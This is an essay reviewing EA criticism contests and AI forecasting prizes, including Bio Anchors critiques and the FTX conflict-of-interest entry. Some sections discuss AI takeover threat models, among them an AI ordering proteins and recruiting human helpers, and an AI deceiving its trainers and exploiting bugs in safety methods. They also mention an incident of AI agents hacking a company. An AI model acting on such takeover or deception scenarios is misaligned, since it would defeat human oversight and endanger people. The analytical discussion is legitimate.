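Leech, who runs a research consultancy, read 170 of the entries, almost exactly half. He thought the contest had produced "dozens of new points", but that most people made the same ones, some of which dated back to 2011. Academics tended to criticise the movement as it had been in about 2015, before much of it turned towards the far future. Some criticised only a 2009 text by Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of EA, and assumed that their criticism applied to the rest of EA. Other entrants wanted to split the movement in two, or worried at length about names. Leech thought many of the suggestions would have made EA more like everyone else.

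Leech suggested that critics may repeat themselves because the movement ignores them, or because they don't read one another and there are only so many obvious objections to make. These explanations have very different implications, but his account gives no way to choose between them. He didn't tally the points, and he removed his examples because he thought them unkind. He was also judging critics of a movement he belonged to. He did consider one old complaint correct, which was that EA's choice of causes depends on delicate philosophical questions and that, apart from a few academics, its members mostly don't act as if they knew this.

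If discussion is lopsided because the pool of arguments is lopsided, then $120,000 was a reasonable price for the dozens of new points the contest produced, even though the repeated entries added little.

Leech's explanation for why so few of the winners were fundamental critiques is harder to accept. He argued that a fundamental challenge doesn't persuade readers when they read it, but shifts what they notice and changes who they are over about three years, after which they neither remember the essay nor feel grateful to its author. This surely happens sometimes. But one could use the same argument to defend any contest that had no effect, since even a successful contest would show no visible results for three years.

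### Jennifer Lin and the Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the Biological Anchors report in 2020 to estimate when developers would be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Effective altruists widely used the report to judge how urgent AI risk was.

The method starts with a guess at how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so Cotra averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One was based on the computing power of a human brain. Another, the evolution anchor, was the total computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived. Cotra then estimated how fast developers' "effective" computation was growing, which depends on how much they spend, how cheap chips become and how efficient the algorithms are.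 If training requires *R* times the effective computation developers had in 2020, and their effective computation grows by a factor *g* every year, they will have enough after log *R* / log *g* years. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

Lin made two main objections. Several of the anchors assume that the learning methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if given enough computation. Some people find this plausible because of a theorem that a large enough neural network can represent practically any function. Lin answered that a network may never learn a function it can represent. For example, a simple network trained only on short sums won't learn to add longer numbers, even though the rule is easy and the network is large enough to represent it.

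The other objection concerned the evolution anchor, which supporters treated as an upper limit on the computation needed because, if all else failed, developers could in principle rerun evolution on computers until it produced intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended this use of the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that the report was valuable for the limits it set. Lin pointed out that someone would first have to decide which designs the search should cover. Too narrow a range may exclude whatever makes brains work, while a search over too wide a range may never finish. Until someone knows how to draw the boundary, adding up the computation that evolution used doesn't give an upper limit.

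One reader pointed out in reply that the technical argument covered only feedforward networks, the simplest kind, which have no memory, when other designs were already doing far better. Lin agreed, and said the argument was meant to show that the theorem was no evidence for scaling and to illustrate how somebody might analyse the other designs. Another reader searched Cotra's report for the theorem and couldn't find it, so Lin may have been answering an argument that Cotra hadn't made.

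The most useful exchange took place on LessWrong, where Lin posted *A review of the Bio Anchors report* after winning the prize. A commenter suggested that the whole disagreement depended on one number, the probability that the brain contains some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack and that an imitation of evolution would miss. Lin seemed to put it at 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the commenter thought 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description and added that as long as people can choose that number freely, those who choose a high one will be unmoved by the rest of the calculation. The two had found something close to a shared crux in a couple of comments, though neither had a way to test it. At least one contest judge also reported becoming less convinced by the evolution anchor.

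The forecast turned out to be too late, not too early as Lin's doubts had suggested. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed its record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By February 2026, informed guesses for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Alexander relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and a 2023 successor with what happened. The models had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. In the models, algorithms became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the real figure was about 3. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

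That difference matters because it compounds. Suppose developers in 2020 had twelve orders of magnitude to go. They would need about 22 years if growth were 3.6 times a year, and about 12 if it were 10.7 times. Correcting only the figure for algorithms reduces the 22 years to about 13.

Cotra had based her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote in the report that this was the part of the model that had received the least thought. A red team could have started there, but Lin didn't, and Alexander's review of the report's best critics omits Lin. Alexander credits Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, with noticing in passing how weak the estimate was. He credits Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with guessing that algorithms would improve faster and objecting that the model used fixed values where it needed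 ranges.

Hobbhahn's complaint is very close to the one Bates made about GiveWell. So Bates, though writing about charity spreadsheets, may have been the prizewinner whose advice would have improved the AI forecast most. The judges had written of Lin's objections that if the forecast was misleading, "this may well be why", but those objections turned out not to be the reason. Developers kept scaling up descendants of the 2020 methods while adding new training techniques, and the results are strong evidence against the idea that those methods lacked something essential. Lin's reasoning about the evolution anchor has held up better, but it has mattered less. Alexander found that removing every anchor except the most plausible one, which is based on the human brain, barely changes the model's result.

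Lin deserves credit for the broader warning that a single uncertain number could outweigh the rest of an elaborate calculation. This did happen, although with a different number from the one Lin focused on.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes Alexander's verdict and gives Cotra less credit, arguing that her estimate of how much computation AGI needs was also badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked the whole method before the contest, arguing among other things that the dates were too late. He believes his critique had roughly no effect on Open Philanthropy. Cotra did move her median to 2040 during 2022, but for her own reasons and in the opposite direction from Lin's review.

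### James Fodor on AI takeover

James Fodor's entry did not win a prize, though the judge who had changed their mind about the evolution anchor recommended it. Fodor examined three recent essays, by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, which argue that advanced AI systems could seize control of the world. He argued that all three skipped the practical steps this would require.

One such step in the essays is the assumption that more and cleverer researchers mean faster scientific progress. Fodor replied that the number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in discovery. He thought that institutions, instruments and data often determine the pace instead. AlphaZero, the program that mastered the board game Go within days by playing against itself, is a poor guide to scientific progress, because a scientist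 can't "research against itself" and has to get answers from nature.

Fodor next considered the weapons an AI might use. Yudkowsky had described an AI ordering proteins by email and using them to build microscopic machines that kill everyone. Fodor observed that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to full production, and argued that a killer bacterium would need laboratory work and trials on living things, including people, to work the first time.

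Finally, the AI would need human helpers. Fodor doubted that a system communicating by text or video could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon did, and saw no reason why skill at solving problems should bring social skill. The AI would depend on any human front man it used, and governments could freeze its accounts if it relied on money.

The commenters were friendly but mostly unpersuaded. The longest reply came from someone who thought the topic badly neglected. They argued that intelligence can replace a lot of experiment, much as expert players finish a video game far faster than good ones, and that an AI would need only one of many possible technologies to work. They expected swarms of microscopic robots between a day and five years after human-level AI, and guessed that Fodor might say three to ten years. If that guess was right, the two disagreed less than it seemed. The commenter also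 said that AI systems would learn social skills by reading the internet and talking to millions of people.

Joseph Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI Fodor had praised, corrected a definition that Fodor had attributed to him. Another reader suggested that good enough simulations could replace many experiments. Fodor had asked for a worked account of how long the physical steps would take, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

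His doubt about social skills has held up worst, since developers now train chatbots on much of the internet and on conversations with users. The argument about factories, materials and testing is still the strongest part of the essay. But it is a stronger argument against a fast takeover than against a takeover at all, since a slower AI might wait until people had built the factories it needed.

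### Friendly corrections and deep challenges

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI and public policy, entered an essay criticising the contest itself. He liked the question of how far an entry changed the judges' minds, and thought the organisers should have stopped there. In his view, by adding seven qualities to look for, they had told critics what kind of criticism they would welcome. The request for constructive suggestions bothered him most, because he thought an organisation that wants to hear about problems only from people who have solutions will miss many of them. He also noted that insiders would do the judging, and that the explanation of "critical" was mostly reassurance that an entry need not disagree with anything.

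Mowshowitz listed 21 assumptions that he believed the movement was not really willing to question, including utilitarianism, quantification and a duty to recruit others. He strongly disagreed with 13 of them. His essay relies on a close reading of tone, and he conceded that a literal reading of the rules often did not support him. He added that the list of winners would be an informative experiment.

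The prizes give a mixed picture of what the judges valued. They paid Gloor $20,000 for a piece they called abstract and at times speculative, with only a few practical suggestions, so they probably did not reward only tidy fixes. They also paid Mowshowitz $1,000, although many of them disagreed with him. But the largest award went to a friendly and highly practical review of an organisation the judges admired. Years later, one forum user, citing Mowshowitz, wrote that they had considered entering a fundamental critique but doubted it would be welcome. Either the contest rules or Mowshowitz's essay may have discouraged that person.

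Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, described a different obstacle, which he called "EA judo". When someone makes a valid criticism of the movement, its members answer that the critic has helped them do good more effectively and has therefore strengthened the case for EA. They can always answer this way because the movement defines itself as the attempt to do the most good, so any failure to do good becomes a bug to fix. The answer fails only when the critic denies that people should organise their lives around doing the most good. Nielsen comes close to denying this in his notes, which he had not aimed at effective altruists.

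The panel awarded the notes $5,000, and several judges adopted the phrase "EA judo", which is itself a fairly good example of EA judo. To avoid this problem, Nielsen suggested a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA, perhaps united by some other ideology, but nobody tried it. That panel would probably have chosen different winners, and comparing the two lists would have shown how much the results depended on who was judging.

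Alexander took nearly the opposite view to Mowshowitz. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022), he described psychiatrists at a conference who will cheerfully agree that their field is racist, sexist and blind to the evils of capitalism. Such sweeping criticism does not require anyone to do anything in particular. According to Klee's summary of the argument in *Effective criticism*, narrow questions about particular facts and claims are both more effective and more annoying.

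In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander also compares a critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants with a broad attack on the movement's individualism. He says he could easily have predicted the conclusion of the second before reading it, but not that of the first. Predictability is a good test of how much a reader learns, because a critic who would have reached the same verdict whatever the facts provides no evidence for it. But a predictable conclusion may still be true, and people may find it easy to applaud because they have decided to do nothing about it.

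The traceable results of the contest support Alexander, since they came from narrow work, but results of that kind are also the easiest to trace. Both men leave out criticism that is specific but not technical. One forum user remarked that people in the movement would happily discuss a flaw in a discounting formula but were less open to practical criticism or criticism of particular individuals. The contest received one entry of that sort.

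### The entry on Sam Bankman-Fried

On 31 August 2022, the day before the deadline, a pseudonymous author with no ties to EA published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. It was about the movement's dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder who had pledged his fortune to EA causes. The author argued that this gave people in EA a motive to protect his reputation and play down criticism of him, perhaps without noticing. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had received his money and presented him as a role model. The author warned that if he were ever caught up in a scandal, the movement would suffer too. The author found only two safeguards, forum debate and invitations to criticise, and thought them nowhere near enough.

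The author also admitted to an incentive not to antagonise the jury. They might have added that the prize money came from FTX.

The entry won no prize, though one judge later listed it, with some hesitation, among the near misses. A reader commented on the winners' announcement that they would have liked to see somebody ask where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from, and another reader linked to the essay. The first reader then posted a harsher comment, which drew many downvotes, and deleted it out of what they later called a bit of cowardice. FTX collapsed in November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

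There is a serious case for counting this against the contest. The entry identified the movement's largest exposed risk ten weeks before it came true, and its author was the kind of outsider the organisers had hoped to attract. The conflict-of-interest rules covered judges who worked for an organisation under criticism, but not the whole contest's dependence on one man's money. Vaintrob and colleagues' announcement had quoted William MacAskill, a member of the Future Fund's team, on his fear that people might come to need certain beliefs to get funding. The advice against criticising individuals can't have helped, since no one could discuss this risk without discussing Bankman-Fried.

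The judges gave Jan Kulveit $1,000 for a list of ways money can make things worse, which used invented examples, so they were not hostile to the general theme. The essay that named a donor won nothing. This is a single comparison, and Kulveit may have written a better essay, but it fits the pattern the author had described.

Some of the warning signs were also public. *How could we have avoided this?* (2022), a forum post written after the collapse, mentions that about half the staff of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left at one time, and that his wealth made up a very large share of the movement's money.

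*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* did not, however, say that FTX was stealing from its customers, and its author could not have known. A reader who looked for the essay when the news broke praised it but made the same point. Proving the fraud required the company's accounts, which essayists don't have. Professional investors had put large sums into FTX and missed the fraud too, a point Kaufman (2022) discussed days after the collapse in *If Professional Investors Missed This*. Picking out one essay from 341 also involves a lot of hindsight. If a different donor had failed, or the movement's trouble had come from somewhere else, people would have found a different neglected entry and called it prophetic. Awarding the essay a $1,000 prize in October would also hardly have protected anyone from the collapse the following month.

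All of that is a good defence against the charge of missing a fraud, but a weaker one against the charge of undervaluing the essay's claim that the movement depended on one man and had no proper safeguards. Anyone could have checked that claim in September 2022 without seeing any accounts. The judges ranked this true and important criticism below at least 31 others. The low ranking may reflect the essay's quality, since its recommendations were vague and much of it dealt with the politics of cryptocurrency. But a panel paid for by somebody else, or the hostile second panel that Nielsen had in mind, would at least have ruled out bias as an explanation.

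### What changed afterwards

The contest's clearest result concerns GiveWell's estimate of the value of deworming children, much of which comes from higher incomes in later life. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had not allowed enough for these gains to fade with time. Alex Cohen replied for GiveWell that allowing more for this would lower the estimate, and that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. He expected the critique to affect some future funding. This is about as strong as evidence of a critique's influence gets, because someone at the criticised organisation linked a change in funding to a particular argument.

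The sum is at least sixteen times the contest's prize fund, but this comparison overstates the contest's value, because moving money from one good charity to a slightly better one gains only the difference between them. The judges weren't sure that the three authors had measured the fading correctly. Nobody knows whether the three would have done the work without a prize, and theirs was only $1,000.

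GiveWell also thanked the entrants and invited more such work through a contest of its own. Elizabeth Van Nostrand won $1,000 for warning that the movement encouraged veganism without telling people about the nutritional risks. She later got a grant to test vegans for deficiencies and offer them supplements. An early update reported results for two people, only one of them vegan. Leech, a vegan for ten years, said her essay had persuaded him that the movement's message on diet was wrong and had plausibly done some harm.

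The reviews of CEA and Open Philanthropy won praise and started discussions, but no published account seems to connect them with a specific change. The organisers had talked of meeting the winners to help turn their essays into action. In one case, Sempere had sent a critique privately to the organisation it concerned, and the organisers encouraged him to report within a year on how it had responded, or else to publish the critique.

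Leech announced an "EA Bug Tracker", a public list that would record valid criticisms and whether anyone had addressed them. The idea was sensible because it would have helped answer his own question about why critics repeat themselves. There is little sign that it ever became a working list.

The contest ran only once, and the organisers don't appear to have explained why, but loss of funding is an obvious reason. In November 2022 the team that ran the Future Fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and told grantees that it could no longer support them. That also ended a separate, much larger AI prize competition that the fund had opened that September.

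## Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

Three weeks after the red-teaming contest closed, the Future Fund announced a competition with far larger prizes and a much narrower focus. It published three probabilities about AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone whose argument changed those probabilities enough. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023. Each funder wanted to know whether its reasons for spending money on AI were wrong, so a successful entry should have visibly changed its grants.

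### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that they strongly suspected they were making at least one of three mistakes: their concern with AI was a "misguided sideshow", AI deserved even more of their attention, or they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. The answer would affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to find out whether experts who think the subject is silly could explain the error if they were paid enough.

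The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. By AGI he meant, roughly, programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. If it arrived by 2070, he thought there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. He based the 15% largely on Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. He described all the figures as fair betting odds and did not claim a detailed model behind them.

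An entrant could win $500,000 by moving one of these numbers past a published threshold, and $1.5 million by moving either the 15% or the 20% below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for an essay that became the standard reference on a question or the standard critique of the fund's position, and prizes of $15,000 to $50,000 for other useful work.

Beckstead and his colleagues would judge the entries, but they conceded that entrants might not trust people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. So they arranged for Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to choose a panel of superforecasters to read the most upvoted and nominated entries. If the panel thought an essay deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had passed it over, the fund would pay its author at least $200,000. The fund would do this for at most one entrant on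 each of the three questions.

### How strong an argument had to be

The thresholds are easier to compare as odds. A 15% chance of catastrophe is odds of 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. New evidence multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a catastrophe is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if none is coming.

Raising the probability from 15% to 75% multiplies the odds by 17, from 3:17 to 3:1. The essay would therefore have to establish something 17 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, such as a fact that would hold in 85% of the dangerous worlds and only 5% of the safe ones.

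Reassuring essays needed weaker evidence. Moving Beckstead's estimate of the risk from 15% to 7% required evidence that favoured safety by about 2.3 to 1. A fact that would hold in 70% of safe worlds and 30% of dangerous ones is almost exactly that strong. For comparison, the AI gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by two to one.

| Beckstead's estimate | Prize | Downward threshold | Strength needed | Upward threshold | Strength needed |
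|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070: 15% | $500,000 | 7% | 2.3 to 1 | 35% | 3.1 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070: 15% | $1.5 million | 3% | 5.7 to 1 | 75% | 17 to 1 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% | $500,000 | 10% | 2.3 to 1 | 45% | 3.3 to 1 |
| AGI by 2043: 20% | $1.5 million | 3% | 8.1 to 1 | 75% | 12 to 1 |
| AGI by 2100: 60% | $500,000 | 30% | 3.5 to 1 | none | – |

For the top prize on catastrophe, an alarming essay had to be three times as strong as a reassuring one. This may have been fair, since the fund chose the thresholds for their effect on its plans, and going from 15% to 75% would change those plans far more than going from 15% to 3%. But it made the alarming version of the prize hard to win, however good the entries were. Beckstead's estimate should equal the average of the estimates he might hold after further reading, because otherwise he ought to change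 it now. If his estimate is 15%, the chance that he will honestly raise it to 75% is therefore at most 15/75, or one in five.

### Objections, and an early end

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started writing a case for higher risk but got stuck because he didn't know what Beckstead's cruxes were. They had probably read the same arguments, so some unstated belief must explain their disagreement. Open Philanthropy had commissioned expert reviews of several of the reports Beckstead relied on, and Nostalgebraist worried that some reviewers had disagreed strongly without much visible effect. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had responded to every review and that the reviewers were more positive than Nostalgebraist made them sound.

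Yonatan Cale, who thought humanity was probably doomed, feared that entrants would attack arguments the fund didn't hold. He also feared that the fund would then treat its unclaimed $1.5 million as proof that it was right. He offered $100 of his own money to anyone who could persuade him of the fund's views.

Michael Dickens noticed that the fund had listed working on the wrong parts of the problem among its possible mistakes, but that proving this would not change any of the three numbers. He also thought it would be far easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of solving the problem by a factor of ten than to lower the 15% to 1.5%, although both would affect a grant's value equally. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

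The payment schedule was disputed too. Nuño Sempere, whose estimate of the value of criminal justice grants had won a prize in the earlier contest, wanted the fund to pay for every change in its beliefs, in proportion to the size of the change. Suppose one essay lowers Beckstead's 15% to about 10%, and a second, equally strong essay lowers it to 7%. Under a threshold, the second author could get $500,000 and the first nothing, although the rules let the fund split the credit. A threshold also gives a writer who has evidence on both sides a reason to present only one.

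Owen Cotton-Barratt defended paying much more for big changes in belief. He gave the example of a funder that splits its money equally between plans for early and late AGI. After a one-point change in belief, the funder moves 1% of its money, and that money does about 1% more good, for a total gain of 0.01%. After a ten-point change, it moves 10% of its money, and that money does about 10% more good, for a total gain of 1%, a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large changes were worth more, but still thought it safer to pay people for information than for changing minds.

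Nobody found out who was right, because FTX collapsed more than a month before the deadline. In a note added to the announcement, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid and suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy. Some entrants had already published their work. The Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists essays by Katja Grace, by Steven Byrnes, and by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, so the promise of money may have produced some useful arguments even though the fund never paid for them.

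### Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy's staff explained in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that they didn't want this work to go to waste, so they accepted anything published since the day of the Future Fund's announcement. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set a deadline of 31 May 2023 and offered $225,000 in six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Essays had to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

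There were no thresholds to meet, so judges could reward an essay for changing their best estimate, for changing how uncertain they were, or for clarifying a concept or a crux without changing any number. New considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision, and clearer concepts for 33%.

All the judges worked at Open Philanthropy, some on AI and other catastrophic risks and some on global health. Their names stayed secret so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. In odds, the catastrophe estimates ranged from 1 to 19 up to 1 to 1, a factor of 19. That gap is wider than the shift an essay had to produce to meet the Future Fund's hardest threshold. Open Philanthropy may have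 had as much to learn from its judges debating each other as from the entries.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named the six winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, along with a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its persuasion tournament. The first prizes went to an essay on interest rates by three economists and an essay on evolution by Quintin Pope. David Wheaton won one of the second prizes for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default, and Zach Freitas-Groff won the other for using historical comparisons to estimate the danger. Michael Cohen won one of the third prizes for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

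The other third prize went to Alex Bates, who had also won the largest award in the 2022 contest. He again applied methods for handling uncertainty, this time to survey answers about each step of the argument for AI catastrophe, and combined the answers using the geometric mean of odds. This average is lower than the ordinary one when a few people are very worried. For two people who answer 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and the geometric one is about 9%. Some readers thought his low figure came mainly from this choice, and that the right number from his data was 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean, which has a good record in forecasting, but thought Bates had made a worse mistake by treating people's answers to the different steps as independent.

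### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect AI either to kill them or to make them rich have little reason to save. They would rather spend now, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to get loans.

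In a simple version of the standard economic model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, growth of 2% and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. Adding a yearly extinction risk of 2% raises it to 5%. With no extinction risk but growth of 10%, it is 11%.

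But real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Halperin and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly underestimating it.

The most damaging reply is that nobody makes money by correcting the rate. An investor who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it and profit when others agree. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that an investor who bets on early AGI only ties up money until it is worthless to them, because they will be either dead or so rich that it hardly matters. The sensible response is to spend more, but no single person can spend enough to move the market. A commenter on the economists' appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, similarly argued that nobody will pay an analyst to find out whether the world has a 1% or a 10% chance of ending just so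 that a client can spend sooner.

If this is right, low rates are nearly as likely when AGI is close as when it is distant, so their Bayes factor is close to 1 and they should hardly change anyone's estimate. Ted Sanders, another entrant, thought this went too far, because many people with a lot at stake were still acting as if AGI wasn't coming, and that is at least some evidence. Matthew Barnett doubted that expecting AGI would even raise rates. Investors excited by AI, or afraid of missing out on it, might save more to invest in it, which would lower interest rates.

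In 2026 the less reassuring of the economists' two explanations looks better. A commenter in a 2025 LessWrong discussion of the foundation's record, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, noted that some of its advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the market expected. That is evidence about share prices, where the market ought to work better than it does for interest rates. Forecasts have also shortened. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Helen Toner as saying that "long" timelines once meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, but its own example of a long timeline is 2045. Barnett, who uses a demanding definition based on economic growth, also gave a median of around 2045 in December 2025. These cautious dates fall within the 30 years that the low interest rates of 2023 supposedly ruled out.

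None of this refutes the economists, who had acknowledged that the market might be wrong. They turned the essay into an academic paper, and Halperin was still discussing interest rates as a possible signal in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines*. But the essay looks much weaker now as a reason to expect AGI late, which was the use that mattered to Open Philanthropy.

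### Evolution and the "sharp left turn"

Some people who worry about AI expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in what AI systems can do that outpaces the methods for keeping them safe. They often point to human history. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human brains, and humans then went from stone tools to spacecraft in a tiny fraction of that time. Training might likewise produce an AI that learns much faster than the training process itself.

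Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gave a different explanation of the human jump. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of this is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans avoided much of this loss by teaching their children, so knowledge could build up over centuries. AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because training changes the system directly and they can keep the result. Pope concluded that the human jump was a one-off and is no evidence about whether AI will make a similar jump. Pope also considered ways AI could still improve suddenly, such as AI systems doing AI research, and argued that developers could manage them.

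Mowshowitz (2023), the blogger who had criticised the 2022 contest, wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* because Pope had won. He fairly summarised Pope's essay as a claim that this piece of history doesn't support anyone's argument. Other readers questioned the history, since many animals pass information to their young without genes, for example by letting them imitate their parents.

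A reader named Max H made what is probably the strongest objection. Max H argued that a small, gradual improvement might be enough to produce systems that are about as capable as people or more so, and that can think about their own training and deceive the people running it. Showing that there will be no evolutionary-style leap therefore doesn't show that safety methods will keep working. Pope answered that the second half of the essay dealt with AI at or above human level. Max H replied that it still didn't consider what such an AI might do once it could examine the safety methods, including any bugs in them.

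Pope's historical claim has held up better than the conclusion many readers wanted to draw from it. It is still a good reason not to treat one episode in evolution as a forecast. But AI systems now write much of the code that produces their successors, so people who expect a sudden jump in ability no longer need the analogy and can argue from AI research itself, which Pope discussed only after evolution. The recent incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face also suggests that control can fail without such a jump, so the danger could be large even if Pope is right about evolution.

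### What the contest changed

When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, a reader named Chris Leong asked how much the winning entries had changed its views. Schukraft replied that the foundation had no single view, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton." The winners were more skeptical about AI risk than the foundation's staff, which was unsurprising because the foundation had wanted the best challenges to its worldview.

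Shay Ben Moshe then asked whether any submission had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a crux, as the rules had said an entry might, and added that it would be useful to know even if none had. No one seems to have published an answer. The foundation had published the range of its judges' probabilities in March but did not publish a new range in September.

Mowshowitz complained that a great deal of work by entrants and judges would probably go to waste. The announcement said that the judges did not endorse every argument, that they found parts of some essays much more convincing than others, and that they had rewarded some essays for clearly defending a conclusion they rejected. That was honest, but readers could not tell which points had persuaded anyone. Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal to the interest-rate essay months earlier and couldn't see what the judges had found in it.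 Daniel Eth was puzzled because he thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI.

The harshest criticism came two years later from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the foundation had expected AGI too late and put the danger too low. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited its staff and friends to prove him wrong. In the discussion on LessWrong, he said the contest had predictably given all its money to essays arguing for later AGI or lower risk, although in his view the truth lay in the opposite direction. He saw this as typical of an institution that wants to look daring without hearing anything too extreme.

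Yudkowsky is right that the six winning essays were reassuring. One innocent explanation is that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect good evidence to be reassuring. For example, a reassuring fact might hold in 70% of safe worlds and 30% of dangerous ones. A judge who starts with a 15% chance of danger should give it a 64% chance of holding. But if the six winners were independent, all six would be reassuring only about 7% of the time. This calculation is crude, and nobody has published how many of the 135 entries argued for more danger or earlier AGI. William MacAskill also replied to Yudkowsky that people around the foundation had generally expected AGI sooner than its best-known report did. If so, the skeptical essays challenged their views.

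Still, the judges passed over at least one good argument in the other direction. In a critique of the Biological Anchors forecast, Hobbhahn rightly expected algorithms to improve faster than the forecast assumed. A reader listed the critique among the contest's neglected highlights.

The foundation has since changed its views in the direction Yudkowsky wanted, apparently without help from the contest. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the second half of 2026, the head of that work reports expecting transformative AI sooner than before, mainly because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth, and daily use of AI. No essay or contest is listed among the reasons. This is only one person's account, and it covers when transformative AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

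Coefficient Giving's spending also rose. It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of the increase is meant to prepare organisations for new donors, which has little to do with anyone's probability estimates. According to the same post, most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer to develop. If that was also true in 2023, an excellent essay on the chance of AGI by 2043 might have changed a judge's mind without changing the grants much.

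### Who should judge

The philosopher David Thorstad, a prizewinner in the 2022 contest, asked Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to add outside judges. He argued that its staff held strong and unusual views about AI and that like-minded groups are prone to polarization, so a contest they judged alone would tend to confirm what they already believed. He said that foundations awarding scientific prizes normally put at most one or two of their own people on the panel, fill the rest with respected specialists, hide the authors' names and allow at least six months for the research.

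Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff, and feared the judges might miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style. But the purpose was to change the foundation's thinking, and "it's harder for an outside judge to represent our point of view." He said the foundation was testing its views in other ways, including an adversarial collaboration with people who disagreed about AI risk.

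A forum user named Larks argued more bluntly for in-house judges. If the panel included a social conservative, an entrant could win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found worthless, and the foundation would have paid for nothing. Thorstad answered that an argument the foundation finds compelling may differ from one that *is* compelling. David Mathers added that a funder could promise to act on the judgment of a more varied group if it thought that group more likely to be right.

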